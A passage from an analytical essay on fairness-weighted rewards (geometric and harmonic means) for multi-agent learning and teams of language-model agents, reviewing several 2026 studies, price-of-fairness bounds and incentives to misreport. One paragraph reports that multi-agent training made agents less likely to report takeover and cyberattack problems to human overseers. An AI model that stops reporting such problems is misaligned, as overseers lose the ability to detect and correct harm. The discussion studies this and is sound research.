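| 1 (arithmetic) | 14% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 51% |
| 0 (geometric) | 63% | 87% |
| −0.5 | 84% | 98% |
| −1 (harmonic) | 94% | 99.6% |

All seven agents learn from this signal. At p = −0.5, six competent agents adjust their behaviour almost entirely to the seventh's reward. The designer would want this if the seventh had few apples because the others were taking them. But early in training, an agent often has few apples because it hasn't yet learned to find them. The others can't do much about that, and meanwhile their policies drift in response to chance changes in its reward.

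The weights are also unreliable because they come from the critic's estimates. If an agent's true expected return is 2 and its critic estimates 1, its weight doubles under the geometric mean, increases 2.8 times at p = −0.5 and quadruples under the harmonic mean. An agent that rarely finds an apple gives its critic few rewards to learn from, so the agent with the largest weight may well have the least accurate estimate.

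The constant ν caps the weights, but at 0.1 the cap is high. An agent expecting nothing still outweighs an agent expecting 20 by about 200 to 1 under the geometric mean and about 40,000 to 1 under the harmonic mean. Raising ν to 1 would lower these ratios to 21 and 441, but a larger offset also gives less protection.

Smaller updates helped somewhat. Xu and colleagues also suggest encouraging agents to explore more, so that a weak learner doesn't stay stuck, and freezing the best learners while the worst catch up. SOTO's schedule might help too, since its agents learn to earn some reward for themselves before the welfare weights take over. But Zimmer and colleagues tested it only at p = 0.1, where the weights are much milder.

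Neither of Xu and colleagues' papers tests the harmonic mean, which has an exponent of −1. The lowest exponent in the June experiments was −0.5, and training was already unstable at that value, so training with the harmonic mean would probably need even smaller updates and more careful tuning.

Maximising the harmonic mean itself, instead of the negative sum of reciprocals, would not avoid this in Fair HATRPO. The harmonic mean's slope never exceeds the number of agents, but for a given starting position, the two signals differ only by a factor that is the same for every agent. Fair HATRPO scales each update to fit its cap on policy change, so a common factor makes no difference. The weakest agent in the table would still have 94% of the weight.

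## Should a weak agent be protected when the agents are only tools for a task?

An agent in Clean Up that ends up with few apples may deserve protection if somebody depends on those apples. But when language models work together on a proof or a program, the user usually wants one correct result, so an agent that contributed nothing to it hasn't lost anything.

In many of these teams, every agent runs the same trained network and differs from the others only in what it has read and written so far. A weak agent is then a run that went badly, and anything learned from the good runs improves every agent.

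### Paying for the best answer

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, train teams of this kind to organise themselves. Each of the N agents works on its own copy of the problem, with no leader and no assigned roles. Agents can send messages and choose when to read them, but they can't see each other's reasoning. Each may generate up to L tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. All of them receive the same team reward:

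R = S × (1 − 0.25 × fraction of the team's N × L tokens used)

S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the right answer and 0 if none does. It is therefore the maximum of the agents' separate scores, which is at the opposite end of the power-mean family from the rules that protect the weakest agent. A successful team gets 0.875 if it uses half its tokens and 0.75 if it uses them all. A failed team gets 0 however few tokens it uses, because penalizing failed teams for token use would reward a struggling team for giving up early.

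With right-or-wrong answers, the means differ sharply:

| Correct agents out of four | Maximum | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean, harmonic mean and minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The protective rules would also make learning very slow here. Suppose each of four agents independently has a 30% chance of being right. At least one is right in 76% of attempts, but all four are right in only 0.8%, and the geometric mean is zero in every other attempt. Jha and colleagues' method compares eight attempts at each problem, and the agents learn nothing from a problem when all eight get the same reward. With the geometric mean, that would happen on about 94% of problems.

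Jha and colleagues reject the sum because it would give larger teams higher scores just for having more agents. They reject the average because it rewards every agent for its own correct answer, so the agents may work alone and then try to persuade one another to agree.

The objection to the sum doesn't matter for their training runs, because every team had four agents and the sum was always four times the average. Their method subtracts the mean reward of the eight attempts and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the factor of four, so the sum and the average would have given the same training signal. The objection to the average is more serious, but they didn't test it by training a team on the average. An average would still give agents a reason to help each other, since a teammate's correct answer raises everyone's reward. A second correct answer adds as much as the first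 under the average, but nothing under the maximum.

If the user can recognise a correct answer, as when a program passes its tests, a second one adds little. But if four agents give four different answers and the user can't check them, having one right answer among them is little help. The maximum is therefore a good training reward for tasks with a reliable check, but more doubtful for other tasks.

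### When agents keep information to themselves

In Jha and colleagues' first test, agents must share what they know. Each of four agents receives a private number between 1 and 99, and the team succeeds if any agent submits all four in ascending order. The second test is a maze with 27 dead ends, one of which is the exit. Each agent explores its own copy, and the team succeeds as soon as one gets out. Any agent could find the exit alone, but a full search usually takes more tokens than one agent has.

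| Training | Sharing numbers | Finding the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.6% | 84.9% |
| Team reward | 93.2% | 89.6% |
| Individual rewards | 12.5% | 90.6% |
| Imitation of successful teams | 34.9% | – |
| Team reward without messages | – | 70.3% |
| Agents trained alone, best of four | – | 80.2% |

In the number task, most teams trained with the team reward learned an efficient routine in which each agent broadcast its number once. Imitating successful teams worked less well, perhaps because agents also copied those teams' redundant messages. With individual rewards, agents increasingly read their teammates' numbers before sending their own, and many eventually sent nothing. Sending a number uses tokens and helps only the other agents, but no agent can answer if they all wait.

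A shared reward removes this problem, but it doesn't have to be the maximum. The sum and the average would also reward an agent for helping its teammates, so the gap between 93% and 13% is evidence for sharing a reward but doesn't show which mean to use.

In the maze, individual rewards did about as well as the team reward. Jha and colleagues see no conflict of interest there, because reports from teammates help each agent find the exit. But the episode ends when one agent gets out, and under individual rewards only that agent gets the reward, so a useful report can help a teammate get it instead. The agents may have kept sharing because, before reinforcement learning, the researchers had trained them to imitate scripted explorers that reported dead ends to each other. Agents in the number task had no such demonstrations.

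The team reward also didn't produce strong individual agents. When a single agent from the trained maze team worked alone, its success rate was 8.3 percentage points lower than that of an agent trained alone. The demonstrations may partly explain the gap, since only the team's included messages. This weakness matters only if the agents sometimes have to work alone.

The models were small, with 0.6 billion parameters for the number task and 1.7 billion for the maze, and the researchers trained only once per condition. The percentages are averages over six random seeds, but those seeds varied only the evaluation. A lucky training run probably can't explain the gap between 93% and 13%. The one-point difference in the maze is too small to mean anything.

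### Adding up what an organisation earns

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) train a 120-billion-parameter model to run an organisation in which one agent acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists. The reward is the sum of what all the agents' actions earn before a deadline, from sources such as changes in a portfolio's value or the share of tests that a program passes.

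Jha and colleagues' objection is weaker against this kind of sum. A sum of individual scores would double if two agents each submitted the same correct answer, but a portfolio's value doesn't double when a second agent helps manage it. If the team's output is additive, the sum measures what the owner wants.

Zarov and colleagues also deliberately favour larger teams. They deduct a penalty for each specialist the chief executive could have hired but didn't, so that the model practises working in an organisation. Jha and colleagues' token penalty has the opposite effect, since it favours teams that succeed with less work.

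This reward doesn't protect weak specialists, and the chief executive can fire one at any time. Firing a specialist ends one run of a network that all the other agents are still using. Giving priority to the worst specialist would make it harder to drop a role that the task didn't need.

After training, the organisation with eight hires scored higher than a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and 3.6 percentage points higher on average across all 16. On an advanced mathematical proof benchmark its score rose from 23.8% to 39.0%, but on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, it fell from 48.3% to 41.6%. Most of the gain came from using more tokens. A single agent with the same token budget achieved about four fifths of the gain, although Zarov and colleagues calculated that the organisation reached similar scores about three times faster.

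The reward covered only the organisation's own results. In safety tests, agents almost always refused to take harmful actions throughout training, but they became less likely to report problems to human overseers in two of three scenarios, one about a takeover and one about a cyberattack. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting fell because training never rewarded it, though their experiments don't isolate the cause. If they are right, the designer should be concerned about the people outside the team whose interests the reward left out. Protecting the team's weakest agent would not have helped those people.

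### Who helped?

Both of these methods give the same credit to every token, whichever agent wrote it. If one agent finds the exit while another wanders around an already explored branch, training reinforces both behaviors. Agents faced the same credit-assignment problem in Clean Up.

Suppose a planner and a coder produce a program together. The planner writes a good or poor plan, the coder works carefully or carelessly, and all four combinations are equally common.

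| Plan | Code | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Careful | 100% |
| Good | Careless | 60% |
| Poor | Careful | 50% |
| Poor | Careless | 10% |

The average score is 55%. An attempt with a good plan and careless code scores 60%, which is 5 points above average, so a shared signal slightly encourages both agents, including the careless coder. Comparing the rows shows that a good plan adds 50 points and careful code adds 40. Relative to each agent's own average, the planner should get +25 for this attempt and the coder −20, which still add up to +5.

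*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) estimates such credits for teams whose agents act in a fixed order. After a batch of attempts, the method fits a regression that estimates how much each agent's choice adds to the team's score, then compares that choice with others the agent might have made. The credit includes effects on later agents, so a planner also gets credit if good plans lead the coder to work more carefully. To estimate those effects, the method generates new continuations from the later agents and scores them with the regression, without running more tests.

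A shared signal would also discourage careless coding eventually, because careless code averages 35% and careful code 75%, but noise slows this down. If every agent adds the same amount of independent variation, the variance of a 16-agent team's score is 16 times that of one agent's contribution. Detecting the effect of one agent's choice then takes roughly 16 times as many attempts.

In simulations with 16 agents, Deshmukh and colleagues found that the error in their credit estimates was about 30 times smaller than with a shared signal. The effect on learning was smaller. With ten agents, regret (the reward lost during training compared with the best possible) was 0.102 for their method and 0.125 for the shared signal. With two agents, the shared signal did slightly better.

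Separate credit can also mislead if it rests on the wrong model of the team. In one of the games tested, two agents score only when their choices match in a certain way, so no choice is good or bad in itself. A regression that gave each agent a separate contribution led to a regret of 0.144, worse than the shared signal's 0.104. Adding terms for pairs of choices lowered the regret to 0.084, but the number of such terms grows quickly with team size.

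Researchers disagree about how much a team of language models needs separate credit for each agent. Zarov and colleagues report that the developers of Kimi K2.5, which can direct several subagents, trained only the directing agent because credit was ambiguous and training was unstable. Zarov's team instead trained all the agents at once with one shared signal, and performance improved. Their result shows that shared credit can work with large batches, but it doesn't show how much faster training would have been with separate credit.

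Better credit assignment helps a weak agent learn without changing the team's goal, whereas the geometric mean changes the goal as well. In the February Clean Up experiment, the fair rule may have worked partly because it gave idle agents a clearer signal. If all the apples had belonged to one owner, a designer could have sought the same benefit through better credit assignment, without accepting a smaller harvest for the sake of equality.

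### Individual correctness or consensus

A team with a single goal may still depend on its weakest member. Deshmukh and colleagues trained four small language models to answer science questions in turn, each seeing the earlier agents' reasoning and answers. They used three rewards: one for individual correctness, one for a correct consensus, and an equal mix of the two. A strict consensus reward, given only if every agent is right, would equal the minimum of the agents' scores. The designer would then have a practical reason to improve the weakest agent, even though its score doesn't matter for its own sake.

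Separate credit helped most when agents had to agree. With the consensus reward and with the blend, it raised the average reward during training by about 0.06 over a shared signal. With individual correctness, the gain was only 0.02, and the shared signal finished slightly ahead. The test used only ten questions, which the researchers had chosen because the agents initially disagreed on them. It also can't show which reward produces the best team, since each condition was scored on its own reward.

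In a coding test, a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser worked in sequence, and the reward was the share of tests that the final program passed. The planner and the reviewer had no scores of their own, so there was nothing to combine with a geometric or harmonic mean. Separate credit cut regret by 61%, but one of the ten tasks accounted for 81% of the improvement in average reward, and the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). Both methods ended with the same reward in 22 of 30 paired runs, so the benefit, if real, was mainly faster learning.

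### An assistant with a welfare score

*GTAlign* uses a geometric mean to combine a score for the user with one for the assistant. Before replying, the assistant writes a table of estimated payoffs for both sides under different kinds of response, such as a direct answer or a clarifying question. It then picks the response with the highest geometric mean. Training rewards the final reply with √(UL), where U is user welfare and L is model welfare.

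Model welfare here has nothing to do with whether a language model has experiences. It is a weighted list of things a developer might want:

| Component | Weight in user welfare | Weight in model welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Answer quality | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Suitable length | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Short reasoning, to save reading time | 0.3 | – |
| Correct format | – | 0.2 |
| Quality of the payoff table | – | 0.2 |

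*GTAlign* requires the total to be zero whenever either score is zero, to stay the same if the scores are swapped, and to rise if one score rises and the other doesn't fall. The first and third requirements conflict when one score is zero, because raising the other leaves their product at zero. The paper also argues that the product directs training towards whichever side is doing worse.

The geometric mean is zero when either agent's welfare is zero, but this gives little protection with these scores. User welfare reaches zero only if the answer is completely wrong and its length and reasoning time are also as bad as possible. A completely wrong answer with full marks for everything else has a user welfare of 0.5 and a model welfare of 0.6, so it scores almost the same under the geometric mean (0.548) as under the arithmetic mean (0.55).

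The researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on four rewards and tested it on mathematics, writing, ambiguous questions and safety. The table shows the resulting user welfare.

| Training reward | Mathematics | Writing | Ambiguous questions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User welfare only | 0.378 | **0.472** | **0.735** | **0.751** |
| Model welfare only | 0.303 | 0.261 | 0.561 | 0.531 |
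| Arithmetic mean of both | 0.292 | 0.397 | 0.618 | 0.620 |
| Geometric mean of both | **0.417** | 0.465 | 0.656 | 0.622 |

Training on the geometric mean gave users more than training on the arithmetic mean in all four areas, although the difference in safety was tiny. As in Clean Up, it also produced a higher arithmetic mean than training on the arithmetic mean itself, and it did so in every area. This suggests that the geometric mean made learning easier and that the arithmetic mean wasn't necessarily a bad goal.

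If only the user benefits, the more relevant comparison is with training on user welfare alone, which gave users higher welfare in three of the four areas. But the geometric mean gave better answers in all four, so a designer who cares mainly about answer quality might change the weights in the user's score before adding a second party.

Human raters gave the *GTAlign* model an average of 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.73 for a model trained only to imitate good examples. They didn't rate the models trained on user welfare alone or on the arithmetic mean, so their ratings aren't evidence for the geometric mean in particular.

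The company that runs the assistant does have its own interests. It saves money on short replies if it charges a flat subscription, and earns more from long ones if it charges by the token. *GTAlign* lets a company edit the payoff table while the assistant is answering, for example to subtract the cost of tokens from the user's payoffs. The paper acknowledges that a company could use this to put its profits ahead of its users, and presents multiplying the welfare scores as a safeguard, because the product approaches zero when the user's welfare is neglected. But a company that can edit the table can also raise the user's welfare numbers.

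## What does protecting the weakest cost, and can agents exploit it?

Protecting a weak agent usually lowers the others' scores, and the loss is easiest to calculate when two agents share one resource. Suppose the resource is a machine that runs for 12 hours. Agent 1 makes 9 units an hour on it, agent 2 makes 1, and each agent's score is the number of units it makes.

Each unit for agent 2 uses an hour in which agent 1 could have made 9. Under a power mean with exponent p, a unit for agent 2 is worth (x₁/x₂)^(1−p) units for agent 1, so the best division is the one where this exchange rate equals 9. For general hourly rates a and b, with h₁ and h₂ hours, the condition is

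(ah₁ / bh₂)^(1−p) = a/b

which rearranges to

h₁/h₂ = (a/b)^(p/(1−p))

At p = 1 a unit counts the same whoever makes it, so agent 1 gets all 12 hours.

| Rule | Hours | Units made | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (p = 1) | 12 and 0 | 108 and 0 | 108 |
| p = 1/2 | 10.8 and 1.2 | 97.2 and 1.2 | 98.4 |
| Geometric (p = 0) | 6 and 6 | 54 and 6 | 60 |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 3 and 9 | 27 and 9 | 36 |
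| Minimum | 1.2 and 10.8 | 10.8 and 10.8 | 21.6 |

Under the geometric mean, the exponent in the formula is zero, so the agents get equal hours however productive they are. Under the harmonic mean, it is −1/2, and the less productive agent gets three times as many hours as the other. If the agents are contributors, shifting hours to the less productive one only wastes output. If they are beneficiaries, the designer has to decide whether moving from the geometric to the harmonic mean is worthwhile when agent 2 gains 3 units and agent 1 loses 27.

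Early Wi-Fi networks protected their slowest devices in a similar way, by accident. Devices using the 802.11b standard normally sent data at 11 megabits per second (Mb/s), but dropped to as little as 1 Mb/s when the signal was poor. The protocol gave every device the same long-run chance to send a packet, so devices with packets of similar size ended up with equal throughput, as they would if the network maximized the minimum throughput. *Performance anomaly of 802.11b* reports that a single device at 1 Mb/s reduced the throughput of every 11 Mb/s device to below 1 Mb/s. In *Time-based Fairness Improves Performance in Multi-rate WLANs* (2004), Tan and Guttag argue for equal airtime instead, which corresponds to maximizing the geometric mean. For one device at 11 Mb/s and one at 1 Mb/s, ignoring overheads, equal throughput gives each about 0.9 Mb/s, while equal airtime gives them 5.5 and 0.5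 Mb/s.

### The price of fairness

Farias, Trichakis and Bertsimas, in *The Price of Fairness*, introduced a standard measure of this cost:

price of fairness = (highest possible total − total under the fair rule) / highest possible total

In the machine example, maximizing the geometric mean loses 44% of the maximum total reward, compared with 67% for the harmonic mean and 80% for the minimum. The loss depends on how unequal the agents are. When two agents share a machine, it is (1 − b/a)/2 under the geometric mean, which never reaches 50%, and 1 − √(b/a) under the harmonic mean, which approaches 100% as agent 2 gets slower.

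The loss from sharing is large partly because the machine's output grows in proportion to the hours. If each agent's output grew with the square root of its hours instead, the geometric mean would still give them 6 hours each, but the loss would fall to 22% of the maximum total output.

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, bound the price for every power mean with an exponent below 1. For n agents the price is at most

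1 − the lowest value, for x between 1 and n, of (x^c + n − x) / (x^c + (n − x)x)

where c = 1 + 1/(1 − p). The value of c is 2 for the geometric mean, 1.5 for the harmonic and 1 for the minimum. The resulting limits rise steeply with the number of agents:

| Agents | Geometric | Harmonic | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 9.7% | 11% |
| 10 | 47% | 56% | 67% |
| 100 | 81% | 90% | 96% |

In *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, Cao, Ding and Granot (2023) lower the geometric mean's limit for two agents to 6.7% and prove that it can't be lowered further. The other limits are also close to what can happen. Bertsimas and colleagues constructed examples for many values of n and p, and in all of them the price of fairness came within 0.023 of the limit.

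One of their examples is a network of 100 users and a chain of ten links, each able to carry 1 unit of traffic. Ten users each need a different link, and the other 90 each need all ten links at once. The sum is highest when the ten local users get 1 unit each, for a total of 10. Maximizing the geometric mean gives each local user 0.1 units and each long-distance user 0.01, for a total of 1.9. The loss is 81%, which is exactly the limit.

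These limits depend on two assumptions. One is that every agent could reach the same maximum score if the designer cared only about that agent. The machine doesn't meet this assumption, because agent 1 could make 108 units and agent 2 only 12, so it loses a far larger share of the total than the limits for two agents allow. Bertsimas and colleagues also give a formula for unequal maximums. For two agents and a ratio of 9 to 1, the limits are 44% for the geometric mean and 67% for the harmonic mean, and the machine's losses reach both.

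A designer can make the maximums equal by dividing each agent's score by its own maximum. On the machine, each agent's score is then its fraction of the 12 hours. The scores add up to 1 for every way of splitting the full 12 hours, so no rule lowers the total. Cao and colleagues consider this reasonable when the scores only describe preferences, but not when they measure something with its own value, such as years of life, minutes of delay or money. The geometric mean still gives up the 48 units after this change, but the new total doesn't show the loss.

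The other assumption is that the designer can average outcomes, for example by having agents take turns or draw lots. Suppose two agents can receive (100, 1), (1, 100) or (10.1, 10.1). The geometric mean is highest for the even outcome, because its product is 102 and the others' is 100. Choosing it reduces the total reward by 80%, even though both agents have the same maximum. If the agents can alternate between the lopsided outcomes and only their long-run averages matter, each gets 50.5 and no total reward is lost. Much of the apparent loss from fairness can therefore come from not letting agents take turns.

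Worst cases may also be unusual. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026) points out that the loss can approach 100% as the number of agents grows, but may be small when their utilities are similar. In the Clean Up experiments, moderately fair rules didn't reduce the harvest.

Choosing the sum, or a mild exponent, leaves less for the worst-off agent. On the machine, agent 2 gets 6 units under the geometric mean and 9 under the harmonic, which are 44% and 17% less than the 10.8 it could have. Bertsimas and colleagues show that when n agents have the same maximum, the fraction the worst-off agent gets of what the minimum rule would give it can fall roughly as 1/n under the geometric mean and 1/√n under the harmonic. With many agents, the geometric mean may give up most of the total and still leave somebody with very little, as happens to the long-distance users in the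 network.

Fairness can also slow learning. In *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury (2026) return to the problem of choosing among k drugs for T patients, where the mean is over patients, not agents. They show that the unavoidable regret scales as √(k/T) for the harmonic mean (p = −1), apart from logarithmic factors, the same rate as for the arithmetic mean. Below p = −1, regret grows faster with k. At p = −2 it scales as k/√T, so with 100 drugs a designer needs about 100 times as many patients to reach the same regret as with the harmonic mean.

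Earlier algorithms incurred this penalty even for the harmonic mean because they tried all drugs equally often at the start. Sarkar and colleagues' algorithm first looks for any drug that clearly works, then pairs each risky trial with a use of that drug. Part of the penalty that seemed to come from strict fairness therefore came from inefficient exploration.

### A member who cannot be helped

Suppose agent 2 makes only 0.01 units an hour. Maximizing the geometric mean still gives it 6 of the 12 hours, in which it makes 0.06 units, while agent 1's output falls from 108 units to 54. Maximizing the harmonic mean gives agent 2 11.6 hours, in which it makes 0.12 units, and agent 1's output falls to 3.5. If agent 2's rate drops to exactly zero, both means are zero for every division of the hours, so neither can help a designer choose one.

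A score that nobody can change is less harmful in principle because, as long as it is positive, it doesn't affect how a power mean ranks the options for everyone else. In practice it can still make their progress hard to detect. If agent 2 is stuck at 0.01 and agent 1 goes from 10 to 20, the harmonic mean rises by 0.05%. A small measurement error that puts agent 2 at 0.011 raises it by 10%, so a training program could easily respond to the error instead of agent 1's progress. The sum of logarithms greatly reduces this problem, since doubling agent 1's score adds 0.69 to it and the error adds only 0.10.

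A designer could limit the damage by, for example, capping the exchange rate, so that a unit for a weaker agent never counts for more than, say, 20 units for a stronger one. An agent making 0.01 units an hour would then get no machine time, because agent 1 could make 900 units in the time this agent needs to make one. An agent making 1 unit an hour would keep its hours. But the cap excludes agents when helping them takes too much from others, however badly off they are. Someone also has to justify the number, since at a cap of 5 the agent making 1 unit an hour would get no machine time either.

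Adding a constant to every score works like a gradual cap. With 0.1 added, the geometric mean gives the agent that gains 0.01 units an hour about 1 hour instead of 6. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (Chen, 2020) proposes objectives that combine priority for the worst-off with the sum, and sets the balance with a single parameter. The parameter is meant to have a practical meaning, which would make it easier to defend than an exponent, but the designer must still choose it.

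A floor guarantees every agent a minimum and then maximises the total. With a floor of 3 units, the original agent 2 gets 3 hours and agent 1 makes 81 units, so the total is only 22% below its maximum. But an agent making 0.01 units an hour can't reach 3 units even with the whole machine, so no division meets the floor. A floor of 3 hours is always possible, but it gives that agent a quarter of the machine's time to make 0.03 units. Neither kind of floor gives priority to an agent just above it.

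The simplest response is to exclude the member. Bei, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation*, exclude any agent that places no value on any of the resource, since giving it nothing doesn't make the division less fair. IT World Canada reports that some makers of Wi-Fi equipment went further and in effect blocked devices that needed speeds below a certain level. That restores everyone else's speed, but the owner of a distant laptop loses a slow connection that worked. In training, exclusion can also remove an agent that scores zero only because it hasn't learned the task yet.

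The generalised Gini rule, which weights agents by rank, would also limit the priority given to the weakest, but in the machine example no choice of weights reliably leads to a compromise. If the lower score's weight is less than 9 times the higher score's, agent 2 gets nothing. If it is more than 9 times, both agents produce 10.8 units, and total output is 80% below its maximum.

All of these replies require the designer to decide how much reward the other agents should lose to help the weakest. The geometric and harmonic means avoid that decision by always giving extra weight to the agents with the lowest rewards. This is admirable when help works, but when it doesn't, the other agents lose a lot of reward for little benefit.

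### Claiming to be faster or slower

So far the designer has known how fast each agent works. If the designer has to ask, an agent that wants more for itself may lie, and the rule determines which lies would get it more.

| Rule | Profitable lie | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Agent 2 claims 10 units an hour | Agent 2 makes 12 units instead of 0, and the total falls from 108 to 12 |
| Geometric | None | Hours stay equal |
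| Harmonic | Agent 1 claims 1 unit an hour | Agent 1 makes 54 units instead of 27, and agent 2 makes 6 instead of 9 |
| Minimum | Agent 1 claims 1 unit an hour | Agent 1 makes 54 units instead of 10.8, and agent 2 makes 6 instead of 10.8 |

The pattern follows from the formula for the hours. When the exponent is positive, claiming a higher rate brings an agent more hours, so agents overstate their rates. A negative exponent leads them to understate, and the further an agent understates, the more hours it gets. Under the harmonic mean, agent 1 gets 10.9 hours if it claims 0.01 units an hour. Agent 2 can also understate its rate, and then whichever agent claims the lower rate gets more hours.

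Agent 1's lie under the harmonic mean raises the total from 36 to 60 because it moves hours to the more productive agent. Misreporting therefore doesn't always cause waste, but the higher total doesn't justify the lie if the designer chose the harmonic mean to protect agent 2.

Agents can't understate their speed as easily if the designer can count their output. An agent that claims to make 1 unit an hour and then delivers 54 units in 6 hours reveals that it lied. To hide the lie, it would have to make only 6 units, fewer than the 27 it gets by being honest. Lying benefits the agent mainly when the designer measures speed in a short trial and sets the hours afterwards, because the agent then has to work slowly only during the trial. The risk comes from agents that act for owners with their own interests or that still put extra weight on their own score, since agents whose only goal is the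 group's objective have no reason to lie.

Wi-Fi devices had an incentive of this kind without making any claims. A device that sends at a lower rate makes fewer errors but occupies the channel for longer. When every device gets an equal number of turns, it takes much of that extra time from the others. A companion paper, *The 802.11 MAC protocol leads to inefficient equilibria* (Tan and Guttag, 2005), analyses how self-interested devices respond. If devices get equal airtime instead, one that chooses a slow rate uses up its own share.

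Rescaling an agent's rewards doesn't change which allocation maximizes the geometric mean, but an agent can still gain by misreporting its rewards in other ways. Suppose agent 1 can make 12 units a day on each of two machines, while agent 2 can make 12 on the first and nothing on the second. Maximizing the geometric mean gives each agent one machine, so each makes 12 units. Now suppose agent 1 claims it can make almost nothing on the second machine. It still gets that machine, because agent 2 can't use it, but it now appears so unproductive there that it also gets nearly half of the first machine's time. Agent 1 then makes almost 18 units, and agent 2 makes about 6.

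Bei and colleagues prove that when resources can be divided finely, lying can at most double what an agent gets under the geometric mean. They call this limit the incentive ratio. *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (2016) reports the same limit for a related market where agents with fixed budgets need resources in fixed proportions, and a lower limit, about 1.44, where agents spend a fixed share of their budget on each resource. The harmonic mean has no such limit on the single machine, where the amount agent 1 can gain depends only on how its true speed compares with agent 2's. If agent 1 is 10,000 times as fast, it gets about 1% of the hours by being honest, but can get nearly all of them with a big enough lie.

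When items are indivisible, agents can more easily spot opportunities to lie. *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations* (2022) proves that any method that always maximises Nash welfare is "obviously manipulable", even with three agents and four items. Under such a method, an agent can sometimes improve its best or worst possible outcome by lying, and can see this without knowing what the others will report.

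A designer can remove the incentive to lie, but only by leaving some of the resource unused. *Mechanism Design for Fair Division* (Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, 2012) starts from the division with the highest geometric mean and lets each agent keep only a fraction of its share. The more an agent's presence harms the others, the smaller its fraction. In the two-machine example, an honest agent 1 doesn't harm agent 2, so it keeps its whole machine. If it lies, it halves agent 2's output, so it keeps only half of its share and makes about 9 units instead of 12. Agent 1 therefore does better by being honest. But even when both agents are honest, half of the time on agent 2's machine goes unused, because agent 2's presence halves what agent 1 could have made alone.

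Cole and colleagues' method guarantees every agent at least 1/e, or about 37%, of what it would get under the geometric mean with honest reports. They prove that no truthful method can guarantee more than 50%. *Truthfulness, Proportional Fairness, and Efficiency* (2012) also cites earlier work showing that no truthful method guarantees a meaningful fraction of the highest possible sum when the numbers of agents and items are unlimited.

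### Holding the group's score down

An agent that can lower its own score can exploit a protective rule without lying. Suppose agent 2 refuses to work unless it gets 9 hours instead of 6. Under the geometric mean, the group's score is 18 with equal hours, 15.6 if the designer gives in, and 0 if agent 2 carries out its threat. A program that maximises the geometric mean and takes the threat as a fact would give in. It would also give in to a demand for 11.9 hours, which still leaves a score of 3.3, and so would a program that maximises the harmonic mean.

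The same threat is weak under the arithmetic mean. If the agents have equal hours and agent 2 stops working, the mean drops from 30 to 27. The designer would lose more than that by giving agent 2 even one extra hour. Agent 1 has far more bargaining power because it produces most of the total. The arithmetic mean gives this power to agents that produce a lot, while the geometric and harmonic means also give it to any agent that can cut its output to zero.

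Agent 2 would lose all of its own output by carrying out the threat, so the designer may not believe it. The designer could remove the reason for the threat by committing to a fixed division in advance or by excluding any agent that refuses to work. Exclusion works only if the designer can tell an agent that won't work from one that can't, which the score alone doesn't show. An agent can therefore exploit a rule that is generous to helpless agents by imitating one.

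An outsider could exploit the same weakness by taking control of one agent in a team of 100 and forcing its score to zero. The arithmetic mean would lose only that agent's contribution, provided the others keep working. The geometric and harmonic means would fall to zero, and the other 99 agents would then have no incentive to perform well.

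## When does a cooperative objective ask an agent to sacrifice itself?

An outsider who forces one agent's score to zero harms the whole group, but an objective can also give the group itself a reason to harm one of its members. Whether anyone should object depends on what that member gives up, so it helps to distinguish between shared losses, altruism and self-sacrifice.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent might get T = 5 for defecting against a cooperator, R = 4 if both cooperate, P = 2 if both defect, and S = 1 for cooperating with a defector. Two agents that cooperate each give up a chance of getting 5, but each gets 4, which is twice what it would get if both defected.

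Altruism describes an agent's aims, whatever reward it receives. An agent with an altruism weight w above 0 may cooperate where a selfish agent would defect, but it can still end up better off, as both agents do at (4, 4).

An agent sacrifices itself when it accepts less than its fallback payoff to raise the group's score. For example, if the fallback is mutual defection, where each agent gets 2, an agent that cooperates with a defector sacrifices itself. It gets 1 and the defector gets 5, which raises their total from 4 to 6.

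### The weakest agent, whoever it is

Suppose agent 1 gets a reward of 10 and agent 2 gets 1 if they don't cooperate. A joint plan would lower agent 1's reward to 1 and raise agent 2's to 11.

| Outcome | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation (10, 1) | 5.5 | 3.16 | 1.818 |
| Joint plan (1, 11) | **6** | **3.32** | **1.833** |

All three means select the plan, although agent 1 loses nine-tenths of its score. The geometric and harmonic means give the most weight to whichever agent has the lowest score, and the plan only changes which agent that is.

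Choosing another exponent wouldn't help. By anonymity, (10, 1) is as good as (1, 10), and by the Pareto principle, (1, 11) is better than (1, 10). Any rule that satisfies both principles, including leximin and the generalised Gini rule, must therefore select the plan. Under the minimum, the two outcomes tie because the lowest score is 1 in both.

The outcomes alone give little reason to object to the plan, since one agent has 1 in both and the other has slightly more under the plan. The objection is that agent 1 already has 10 and would lose 9 of it, but anonymity excludes such facts by design. Excluding them seems right if agent 1 got its 10 by reaching a resource first, but wrong if it produced the 10 by itself. It is also impractical if agent 1's owner can withdraw it from the group.

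Xu and colleagues begin their February 2026 paper on altruism with a harsher case. A strict utilitarian might conclude that a healthy person should give a kidney to a stranger, because the stranger gains more than the donor loses. They use this to argue for replacing the sum of payoffs with the sum of their logarithms. But if the patient is close to death, logarithms strengthen the case for taking the kidney. Suppose the donor's payoff is 10 and the patient's is 1, and a transplant would raise the patient's to 8. The arithmetic mean favours the transplant as long as the donor keeps more than 3. The threshold falls to 1.25 under the geometric mean and 1.03 under the harmonic mean, because rules that give more protection to the worse-off agent can demand a larger sacrifice from the better-off one.

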